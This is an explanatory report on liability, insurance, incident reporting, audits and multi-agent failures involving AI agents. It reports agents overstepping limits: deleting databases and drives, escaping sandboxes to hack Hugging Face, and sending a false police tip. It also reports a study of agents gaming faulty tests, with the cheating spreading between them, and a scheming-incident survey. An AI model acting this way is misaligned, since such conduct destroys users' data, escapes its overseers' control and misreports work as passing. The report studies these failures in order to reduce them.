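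The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be hard for somebody who has seen only a chat window. To make this easier, the Directive requires the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets, once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court presumes the same if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, for example because it lacked legally required logs, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

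If proof remains excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Providers may rely on this defence for strange behaviour by new models. It is much less convincing for a harness that lets an agent delete a home folder without asking, since there have been dozens of public reports of such deletions. A manufacturer that still controls its software through updates cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the sale.

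If a defect in one company's model causes harm through another company's agent, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. Contracts cannot take away that right, though a court may reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault. Free, open-source software that people supply outside a business is exempt, but a company that builds it into a commercial agent is liable for its defects.

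These rules mostly do not cover the losses that agents usually cause, so they are a weaker incentive than they could be. Only individuals, not companies, have a right to compensation, and the Directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

| Harm from a defective agent | Compensation under the Directive |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Family photos deleted, with no other copy | Yes, including the cost of recovery |
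| Family photos deleted, but free to download again | Normally none |
| A file used for both household and freelance accounts | None |
| A company's customer database | None |
| Money sent to the wrong account | None |

The rule in the fourth row is stricter than the one for physical property. If a defective product destroys a laptop used both at home and for work, the owner can claim for the laptop but not for any file on it that served both purposes. The EU set this limit to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. PocketOS would have had no claim even in Europe, because it is a company and its data were professional. Baude's lecture notes would probably not have been covered either.

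### Which products, and in which countries

The Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and products placed on the market earlier stay under the 1985 rules. The original text and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, give the date as "after 9 December", which would exclude that day. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), by the law firm Reed Smith, explains that a correction changed this to after 8 December.

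The cut-off is hard to apply to agents, because a coding agent first released in 2025 may run on a new model by 2027. The Directive's preamble treats a substantial modification, including one made by a software update, as a new release. Replacing the model could therefore bring an old agent under the new rules, but claimants and manufacturers will probably dispute which updates are substantial.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), 12 with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Some have caught up since, but others will be late. On 19 November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would apply only from 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*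 (2026). A person generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so someone can lose a claim because of a delay.

National laws will also differ a little. Finland will not let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, a defence that matters more for AI than for most products. The EU allows countries to drop this defence. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to obtain the presumptions, but the EU may not allow this.

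The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, socialist and green members of the European Parliament called for a new law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). However, the AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do before harm occurs, and fines paid to a government do not compensate people who lose files. Brando Benifei, a socialist member, discusses the gaps that the withdrawal left in an interview with Jahangir (2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

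### What insurers exclude and offer

Insurance pays victims when a bankrupt company could not, but it can also make the company less careful. If the policy covers every accident and the premium is the same for everyone, the invented company gains nothing by buying credentials. If the insurer instead charges 20% more than the expected loss, the premium is $288,000 without the credentials and $14,400 with them, which gives the company a strong reason to buy them. To set that premium, the insurer has to check that the credentials exist and work, which costs money, and it has to know the error rate, which public accident reports do not provide.

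Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broader version, form CG 40 47, removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one, CG 40 48, removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion for some management and professional policies, which applies to almost any use or development of AI.

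These exclusions may change little for a deleted database, because Verisk's standard general liability form already excluded damages for the loss of electronic data. A company would need to claim on its cyber insurance, which often pays to restore data and replace lost income after an attack. Some policies also cover accidental system failures. An agent that deletes a volume with a valid key has neither attacked the system nor made it malfunction, so the deployer should ask the insurer in writing how the policy would treat such a deletion. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product, cyber and professional cover together, since a gap may appear only when they compare the policies.

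Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers aiSure, which pays when a model performs worse than an agreed measure. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that covers losses and legal claims when an AI system underperforms. This kind of cover suits a model whose accuracy can be measured, such as one that sorts invoices. It is harder to provide for an agent that completes 4,999 tasks correctly and then deletes everything. An insurer could instead set conditions that it can inspect, such as a backup under a separate account and a recent test of restoring from it, and refuse to pay if the company lied about them.

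### Does liability reduce accidents elsewhere?

No study has measured whether liability makes AI agents safer. Research on medicine, work, driving and flying gives mixed results.

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between doctors' liability risk and the quality or outcomes of care. Insurance may partly explain this, because most doctors do not pay the compensation themselves. By contrast, *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that hospital safety gradually worsened in five American states that had limited compensation for pain and suffering, compared with states that had not changed their law.

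American employers generally have to pay for workplace injuries through workers' compensation, whether or not they were careless, and many pay higher premiums after accidents. *Compensation Mechanisms for Job Risks* (Moore and Viscusi, 1990) estimated that workplace deaths would have been as much as a third higher without this system. Under workers' compensation, payment is fairly certain and the cause of an injury is usually clear, which is seldom true when an AI agent corrupts a database.

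The evidence on driving is less consistent. Cohen and Dehejia (2004) found more traffic deaths in American states that had reduced drivers' liability through no-fault insurance, and also where more drivers were insured. Loughran (2001) found no effect of no-fault laws on fatal accidents.

The study of small aircraft is the most relevant to AI providers. In 1994, the United States ended manufacturers' liability for most accidents in small planes more than 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) estimated that the change reduced the probability of an accident by about 14%. Owners retired old planes, flew less at night and took more precautions. The result shows that users become more careful when they cannot expect somebody else to pay. It does not show that ending AI providers' liability would be safe, because the aircraft manufacturers could do little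 about planes they had sold long before, whereas an AI provider can update its agent every week.

### Provider or deployer

The argument for making the provider pay for accidental harm is that it trains or chooses the model, designs the harness and sees failures across all its customers. If a better permission rule costs $1 million to build and saves 50,000 customers $100 each, the provider should build it, but no single customer would. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". The administration wants to rely on existing law to hold them liable, but under that law it is unclear whether the builder or the business user would pay.

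Members of Congress have proposed different liability rules for AI. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable for harm even if they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would hold both the developers and the operators of agents liable, but only for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill would probably not cover an agent that deleted its own user's database with a valid key. The Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing further liability proposals (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

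The argument for holding the deployer liable is that it decides what the agent can access, and knows which database is irreplaceable and whether anyone has tested the backup. If the provider had to pay for every lost database, it would either raise prices for all customers, including careful ones, to cover accidents caused by careless ones, or forbid useful work. The aircraft study also suggests that some deployers would take fewer precautions if the provider paid.

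The law could resolve much of the disagreement by treating a deployer's own losses differently from those of outsiders. A company that left a powerful key on the agent's disk and kept no separate backup should bear much of its own loss, and the provider should pay a share if its product did not work as advertised. The company's customers could not have prevented either mistake, so they should be able to claim from whichever company they can identify. The provider and the deployer can then use the logs to dispute how the cost is divided between them.

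## Incident reporting, inspection and outside audit

The logs that help a provider and a deployer divide the cost of an accident can also help prevent the next one, but someone has to use them to find out what went wrong, change a control, and warn others who run similar agents. Companies often have reasons not to disclose accidents, and few laws now in force require them to report those involving agents. Reporting and inspection have a longer history in aviation, surgery and factory safety, and some of that experience applies to agents.

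### From discovery to a changed control

Suppose an agent deletes 3,000 customer records and a clerk notices an hour later. The person on duty cancels the agent's credentials and stops any scripts it started. Before anyone repairs the database, a colleague should copy the evidence to storage that neither the agent nor the repair team can change, because the repair may overwrite traces of what the agent did. The evidence includes the harness's record of tool calls and approvals, the database log, and the exact versions of the model and the harness.

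The company can then restore its service, but it should keep the agent switched off. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the American standards and cyber security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but deployers can use it too.

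Investigators look for causes the company can address, such as an account that let the agent delete records when its task only required reading them, or an alert about mass deletions that went to a mailbox nobody checks. "The agent misunderstood the request" may be true, but it does not suggest a remedy. Investigators should keep looking after they find the first cause, since the 290 reports of file damage averaged about 1.7 causes each.

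After changing a control, the company should test it. It could repeat the original task in a test environment, but an agent may behave differently each time. If the mistake occurs in 5% of runs, the company needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testing a permission is much quicker, because someone can log in with the agent's account and try to delete a record. If the database blocks the deletion, the agent can no longer cause the same accident with that account.

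The people affected by an incident need to hear about it before the investigation is complete. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

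A company can also be slow to discover the accident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model under test at Anthropic that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Under a deadline that runs from discovery, this report would count as fairly prompt, even though the police had gone roughly two months without a warning.

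Other organisations can learn from an accident only if somebody puts the evidence together. After the PocketOS deletion, four companies each held part of the evidence. More than 400 people took part in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and its list of future work includes clarifying how responsibilities are divided among model developers, deployers and users.

### When the remedy is a checklist

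An investigation may lead to a new checklist. For example, before an agent goes live, staff might have to check whether anyone has restored the backup this month, which keys the agent can read, and who is on duty to stop it. The best-known evidence on whether such checklists work comes from surgery.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reports the results of introducing a 19-item checklist at hospitals in eight cities. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients who had operations before the change to 0.8% of the 3,955 who had them afterwards, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The study had no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, so other improvements may explain part of the fall. Staff may also have taken more care because researchers were watching.

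Ontario then encouraged its hospitals to adopt surgical checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014) compared about 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each hospital adopted one. Adjusted deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but chance could explain both differences. The results are compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer deaths to slightly more, so they do not rule out a modest benefit. In a smaller Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015), which introduced the checklist to surgical specialties in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

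The difference may come from how teams used the list. Ontario's hospitals reported very high compliance, but a completed checklist does not show that the surgeon and nurses stopped to talk. Ontario also started with fewer recorded complications, which left less room for improvement.

A checklist for agents should require proof, such as a file restored from last night's backup, and the person who completes it should have the power to delay the launch. It suits new deployments and new permissions better than everyday runs, because a surgical team can pause for a checklist before the first cut, but an agent may start a thousand tasks a day with nobody present. An agent checklist also needs an owner who revises it whenever a model or tool changes, whereas surgical checks stay valid for years.

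### Near misses and the fear of blame

Near misses can reveal a weakness before it does damage. If access limits stop 95% of an agent's destructive errors, as in the earlier example with separate credentials, the company will have 19 near misses for every accident. Hoefer explains that the American guidance covers events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident, and sets up channels for sharing information about them with the government.

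Software can automatically record some near misses, such as a deletion that the database blocked. For others, the company depends on an employee's honesty. Someone who approved a dangerous command and cancelled it just in time may be the only person who knows, and will probably say nothing if the last colleague who admitted such a mistake was reprimanded.

Companies have similar worries about reporting to outsiders. A candid report shows which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that this information is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next accident. Stricter liability could therefore both encourage precautions and discourage reporting.

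Aviation has tried to separate reporting from punishment. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

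NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The agency has no power over pilots and removes names before it shares a report. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA now receives about 100,000 reports a year.

*A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), from the Global Aviation Information Network, describes a 2001 Danish law that made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Danish air traffic control received 15 reports in the year before the law and 980 in the year after. The law also made it an offence not to report, so this protection was not the only reason for the increase.

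These figures show that rules can change how much people report, but not how many accidents the reports prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have improved too.

AI companies could likewise report incidents to a body that cannot punish them. The Trump administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has reportedly taken a step in this direction. It urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page from the software vendor Emergent. Customers could still sue those companies. Within a company, employees could report incidents to someone who has no say over their pay or promotion.

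Reports about agents will go out of date faster than reports about aircraft. An airliner design stays in service for decades, so a warning about a confusing switch remains useful. A warning about how one model reacts to login errors may be useless after the next update, but a warning that a common type of token can delete backups remains useful until the hosting company changes that token's permissions. Each report should therefore name the model and harness versions and describe the permissions separately from the agent's behaviour.

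### What incident counts measure

Public databases are the nearest thing AI has to a shared accident record. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage. Anyone can submit published reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors group reports of the same event. Both rely heavily on the press, so they seldom include accidents that companies don't disclose.

For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation, looked for cases on social media instead. They define scheming as covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of the developer or user, but their count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly going against the user's wishes.

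The researchers searched X for posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI along with misbehaviour or a shocked reaction, and that included an image or a link to a conversation. They found 3,391,950 posts, which a cheap language model filtered down to 183,420. A stronger model then scored these from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. On a test set of 52 posts, its scores agreed with the human reviewers' scores slightly better than the reviewers' scores agreed with each other. A total of 895 posts scored at least 5, which came to 698 incidents after the researchers merged posts about the same event.

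Of the 698 incidents, 516 had the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or doubts about credibility. One scored 8 and none scored 9.

This collection is a poor count of accidents because the scoring instructions required the model to treat doubtful cases as ordinary errors. A blunder that destroyed a database should therefore have scored too low to qualify, though some such blunders probably qualified anyway. The collection includes Kiro's outage at Amazon and a case in which Google's coding agent Antigravity, told to clear a cache, wiped a whole drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstood instructions could explain the more severe cases better than scheming does.

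Other collections give very different totals because they count different things.

| Collection | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Public reports of coding agents misusing file access, including attacks and flaws that harmed nobody | 290 |
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Scheming-related incidents posted on X over five months | 698 |
| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | Cases in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention | 44 so far |

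The unit of counting can be arbitrary, as it is in the OECD's monitor. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) records the study of 698 cases as one entry, and the deletion at PocketOS also has its own entry.

The posts on X, like the 290 reports, are not enough to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents carried out. Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase, while posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold. Incidents per task would have roughly halved if people used agents ten times as much by the end, but more than doubled if use had only doubled. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list wider use, more capable models and changes in reporting as possible causes of the increase, but cannot separate their effects.

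Providers could publish incident rates because they know how many sessions their agents run. A provider that learned of 12 lost production databases in 3 million sessions would report a rate of four per million. The true rate would be higher because some customers never complain, but outsiders could still examine the trend if the provider defined incidents the same way each year.

### Serious incidents under Article 73 of the AI Act

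Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists early warning, accountability and timely correction among the rule's purposes.

An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
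- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

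| Type of incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement affecting several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, or report to the authority if it cannot reach the provider. The provider must investigate, and must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A company that replaces its models every few weeks will need to keep the version involved in the accident.

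When the European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, it expected the duty to apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the July 2026 amendment postponed a different part of the Act, the first three sections of Chapter III. These sections contain the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 73 therefore seems to be formally in force but to have little practical effect until 2 December 2027, when those rules start to apply to listed uses such as hiring.

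Even then, it will not cover many agent accidents. The deletion at PocketOS would not qualify, because a coding agent is not normally high-risk. Near misses don't qualify either, because the definition requires actual harm. An agent that misread 300 applicants' dates would have caused a serious incident only if the error breached a law protecting fundamental rights. The error might have breached such a law if most of the applicants who used the unfamiliar date format were of one nationality.

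Data protection law fills some of these gaps. A company in the EU that accidentally loses personal data must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the loss, unless the loss is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. This rule applies whether or not an AI agent caused the loss.

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. After OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta write that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack at all, since it caused no death, infrastructure failure or serious property damage. The Commission's guidance includes cyber security breaches among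 serious incidents, but it isn't binding.

### Reporting duties in the United States

No American federal law clearly requires a company to report an agent that goes beyond its instructions. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. For example, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, set a deadline of 72 hours instead of 15 days but use essentially the same definition. According to Fischer and Presta, no known case of an agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met that definition.

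The federal government has demanded incident reports without passing a law. In May and August 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website because the practice form it was supposed to use had failed to load. Anthropic reported this itself. The task force then told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Yet *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first formal meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is responsible for building a reporting system for AI developers.

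These American measures are aimed at the companies that build models. A car rental software firm whose agent deletes a database does not have to report the deletion under any of them, although state data breach laws may apply if somebody gained access to personal information.

### What an outsider can check

A company can test its own backups and read its own logs, but it has more trouble convincing others that it looked in the right places and reported everything it found. For example, outsiders still cannot settle the disagreement between Amazon and its employees over an earlier outage, because only Amazon has the records.

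An inspector or auditor with access to records can choose what to examine. They might pick ten dates at random and compare the agent's log with the database's log for each, to see whether any deletions are missing from the agent's log. They can search customer complaints for accidents that never reached the company's incident list. They can also ask reviewers in private whether they have time to read what they approve, since this is hard to answer honestly when a manager asks.

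The strongest evidence that inspections prevent harm comes from factories and other workplaces. California's safety agency randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not selected. The inspected workplaces went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or business survival. Random selection makes this much better evidence than a comparison with companies that volunteer for inspection.

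The California inspectors could order repairs and impose fines, so the result may not apply to a consultant who can only advise. They also looked for lasting hazards, such as a machine without a guard. The nearest equivalents for agents are an access key with more permissions than the agent needs and a backup that the agent can delete. An inspector can find both in a day, and fixing them still gives protection after the provider replaces the model. Tests of the model's behaviour would need repeating after every major update. The benefit would also be harder to measure than in California, where employers had to record injuries, because nobody systematically records lost databases.

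Private auditors are also usually chosen and paid by the company they examine, which tempts them to report favourably. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. At randomly chosen plants, the researchers assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the pollution readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. An auditor of AI agents would face the same temptation, and may have more opportunity to report favourably because there is no agreed limit for agents comparable to a pollution standard.

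### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that contained four commitments but no dates. On 3 December, the White House published deadlines agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company has promised.

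| Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic company standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

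So far, the companies have signed the accord and agreed to the dates. The first deadline has not yet passed, and a company can meet it by hiring an auditor, even if the auditor has not yet examined anything. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, and the last is only to "aim" for a meeting.

Some companies have already gone further after particular accidents. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face hack and let an outside group investigate it. That investigation covered a single past event, but an auditor with continuing access could look for problems that might cause another.

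The promised audits have deadlines, but the terms that will determine their value are still open. Each company is to hire its own auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The White House could reduce that risk by having someone other than the company assign the auditors and recheck part of their work. A company may also replace a model before the auditor has finished examining it, so an audit of how the company approves new models, limits their access and responds to incidents would stay useful for longer.

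The audits are also unlikely to cover many of the accidents that deployers suffer. An auditor who monitors model safety at Anthropic has no reason to examine the tokens on a customer's disk. Amazon and Anysphere are not among the six companies, so the commitments do not require anyone to audit the harnesses of their products, Kiro and Cursor.

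## Agents that work across teams and companies

Most safety measures cover only what a single organisation can see and change. A company can restrict its own accounts and train its own staff, but it cannot read a supplier's logs or correct a customer's records. The measures are also less effective when agents hand work to other agents, because a mistake can pass through several agents before a person sees it.

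### Who can stop an agent and undo its actions

An agent's developer, the company that deploys it and the company that runs the servers can each do things the others cannot.

| Task | Agent's developer | Deployer | Operator of the servers or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access | Builds checks that run before each tool call | Decides what access the job needs | Isolates the agent's machine and network |
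| Trace actions | Gives each agent an identity and logs its tool calls | Decides which logs to keep and who receives alerts | Ties the agent's credentials to one machine so that they fail elsewhere |
| Stop the agent | Builds a stop control that the model cannot disable | Decides what should trigger it and who may use it | Shuts down the machine if the control fails |
| Undo the damage | Records what the agent changed | Decides what to restore | Restores deleted data or reverses transactions |

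Stopping an agent does not undo the damage, so recovery often depends on whoever runs the system that the agent changed. PocketOS would still have needed Railway to recover the volume even if it had switched Cursor off within a minute.

Some of these duties overlap. The developer, the hosting company and an outside firm could each monitor an agent for unusual behaviour, and each may assume that another is reading the alerts, much as a Railway engineer assumed that a colleague was handling PocketOS's ticket.

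Other duties are assigned to nobody. For example, an agent may keep running after the employee who set it up leaves. The developer designed it to run unattended, the hosting company is still being paid, and the deployer believes it has closed the account. Someone has to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials expire or pass to a new owner. The IBM developers who described having limited ownership of other teams' parts faced a similar difficulty inside one company. A deployer may also have duties it doesn't know about, because changing a system's purpose can make the deployer a provider under the EU's AI Act.

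### An order for too many light bulbs

In an invented example, a hotel group needs 1,200 light bulbs, and its purchasing agent orders them from a supplier through an online marketplace. The supplier's sales agent accepts the order, which contains a product code and the quantity 1,200, but no price. The hotel group's agent counts single bulbs, while the supplier's agent counts boxes of ten. The supplier delivers 12,000 bulbs and bills the hotel group $24,000 instead of $2,400.

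All three systems did what their owners had specified. The purchasing agent multiplied 1,200 by the $2 price of a bulb and got $2,400, which was within its $5,000 limit. The marketplace checked that the product existed and that the quantity was a whole number. The sales agent checked the stock and the customer's credit, then replied that it had accepted an order for 1,200.

| Party | What it could see | What it could do |
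|---|---|---|
| Hotel group | Its request for 1,200 bulbs, and a reply that repeated the number | Cancel before dispatch |
| Marketplace | The number in each message, and the group's earlier orders | Hold the order until the buyer confirmed it |
| Supplier | An order for 1,200 boxes from a customer that usually bought 120 | Delay dispatch and ask |

The marketplace and the supplier had the best chance of noticing a problem, because the order was ten times the usual size. But neither knew how many bulbs the hotels needed, and the hotel group could have been refitting every room. The hotel group knew how many it needed, but saw nothing wrong until the lorry arrived.

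Correcting the purchasing agent afterwards would not remove the 10,800 surplus bulbs. The supplier may also have ordered more from the factory to replace them. If the supplier accepts the return for a 15% fee, the mistake costs $3,240 plus transport, and who pays may depend on the contract.

Asking the agents to confirm the order would help only if the confirmation contained new information. If both agents just confirmed "1,200", they would agree and still be wrong. If the sales agent had to state the total price before the order became binding, the purchasing agent could compare $24,000 with its $5,000 limit and refuse, without either company needing to inspect the other's systems.

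### How agents fail together

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote for the country's industry department, lists mismatched meanings among many possible failures. It divides deployments by who sets the rules. One organisation may control every agent, several may agree on shared rules, as in a marketplace, or agents may interact with unknown agents on the open internet. A company can stop controlling every agent involved without noticing, for example when a customer sends an agent to deal with the company's customer service chatbot.

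Even agents that belong to one company can misunderstand each other when they hand over work in ordinary prose. Later agents may accept an earlier agent's error, or several may agree on the same wrong answer. An agent can also carry out an action at the request of another agent that lacks permission to do it. If somebody stops an agent, any agents it started may keep running.

Agents from different companies can also commit their owners to deals that nobody authorised. In the framework's purchasing example, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation lasting several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. On the open internet, a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with. Many of the dangers there are attacks, but a faulty tool in a public directory could also cause accidents at many companies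 at once.

Within one company, the main controls are to:

- replace free text with forms that have required fields
- check the final result against the original request
- check permission again before each important action
- shut down an agent's helpers along with it
- test the whole group of agents together

Companies that deal with each other can add shared definitions, joint records, and a period in which either side can cancel. Under the framework, each company chooses among these controls according to the possible harm.

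The evidence for these failures is uneven. In one study cited by the framework, poor coordination between agents accounted for roughly a third of failures in multi-agent systems. Another study, of more than 350 language models, found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second model is therefore a less reliable check on the first than it appears.

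In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts while helping to organise an event in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share chat and files. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies is one of the recommended controls, but it did not stop the false belief from spreading.

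Less evidence exists about agents that work across companies, because few companies use them that way. Businesses consulted by the Gradient Institute in 2026 rarely connected agents deliberately, and many agents that negotiated with suppliers were still dealing with a human. Many predictions of failure are therefore based on simulations or human markets. One exception comes from German petrol stations, which used pricing software simpler than AI agents. Where only two or three stations competed, margins rose by roughly 36% after they adopted the software, although the programs could not communicate directly.

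The evidence for the controls is even weaker. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains how each should work but has little on how many accidents they prevent in practice. Required fields still seem worth using, because software can easily reject a missing or impossible value. They would not have caught the light-bulb order, because every field in it was complete and valid.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

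An assessor who tests each agent alone can miss what it will do in a group. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. The agents were forbidden to write code just to satisfy a test, and were told to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

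When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of each member's code, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Such cheating could let faulty software reach customers with a record of passed tests.

In one experiment, cheating spread between agents even though an AI reviewer caught it. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the code in the record cheated too. They may have copied the rejected code because it still showed them how to pass the test. Vaid proposes testing whether removing such code from the record would help.

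Warnings from honest agents worked better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, and 82% did when it was marked as accepted. An organisation should therefore let agents object before it marks work as finished, and give someone the power to reverse an acceptance. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which is useful but far from enough.

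The behaviour also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the next problem, however, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

These results may not apply to every group of agents. About 80% of the agents used gpt-5.6-luna, all the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A company should therefore test the model it uses.

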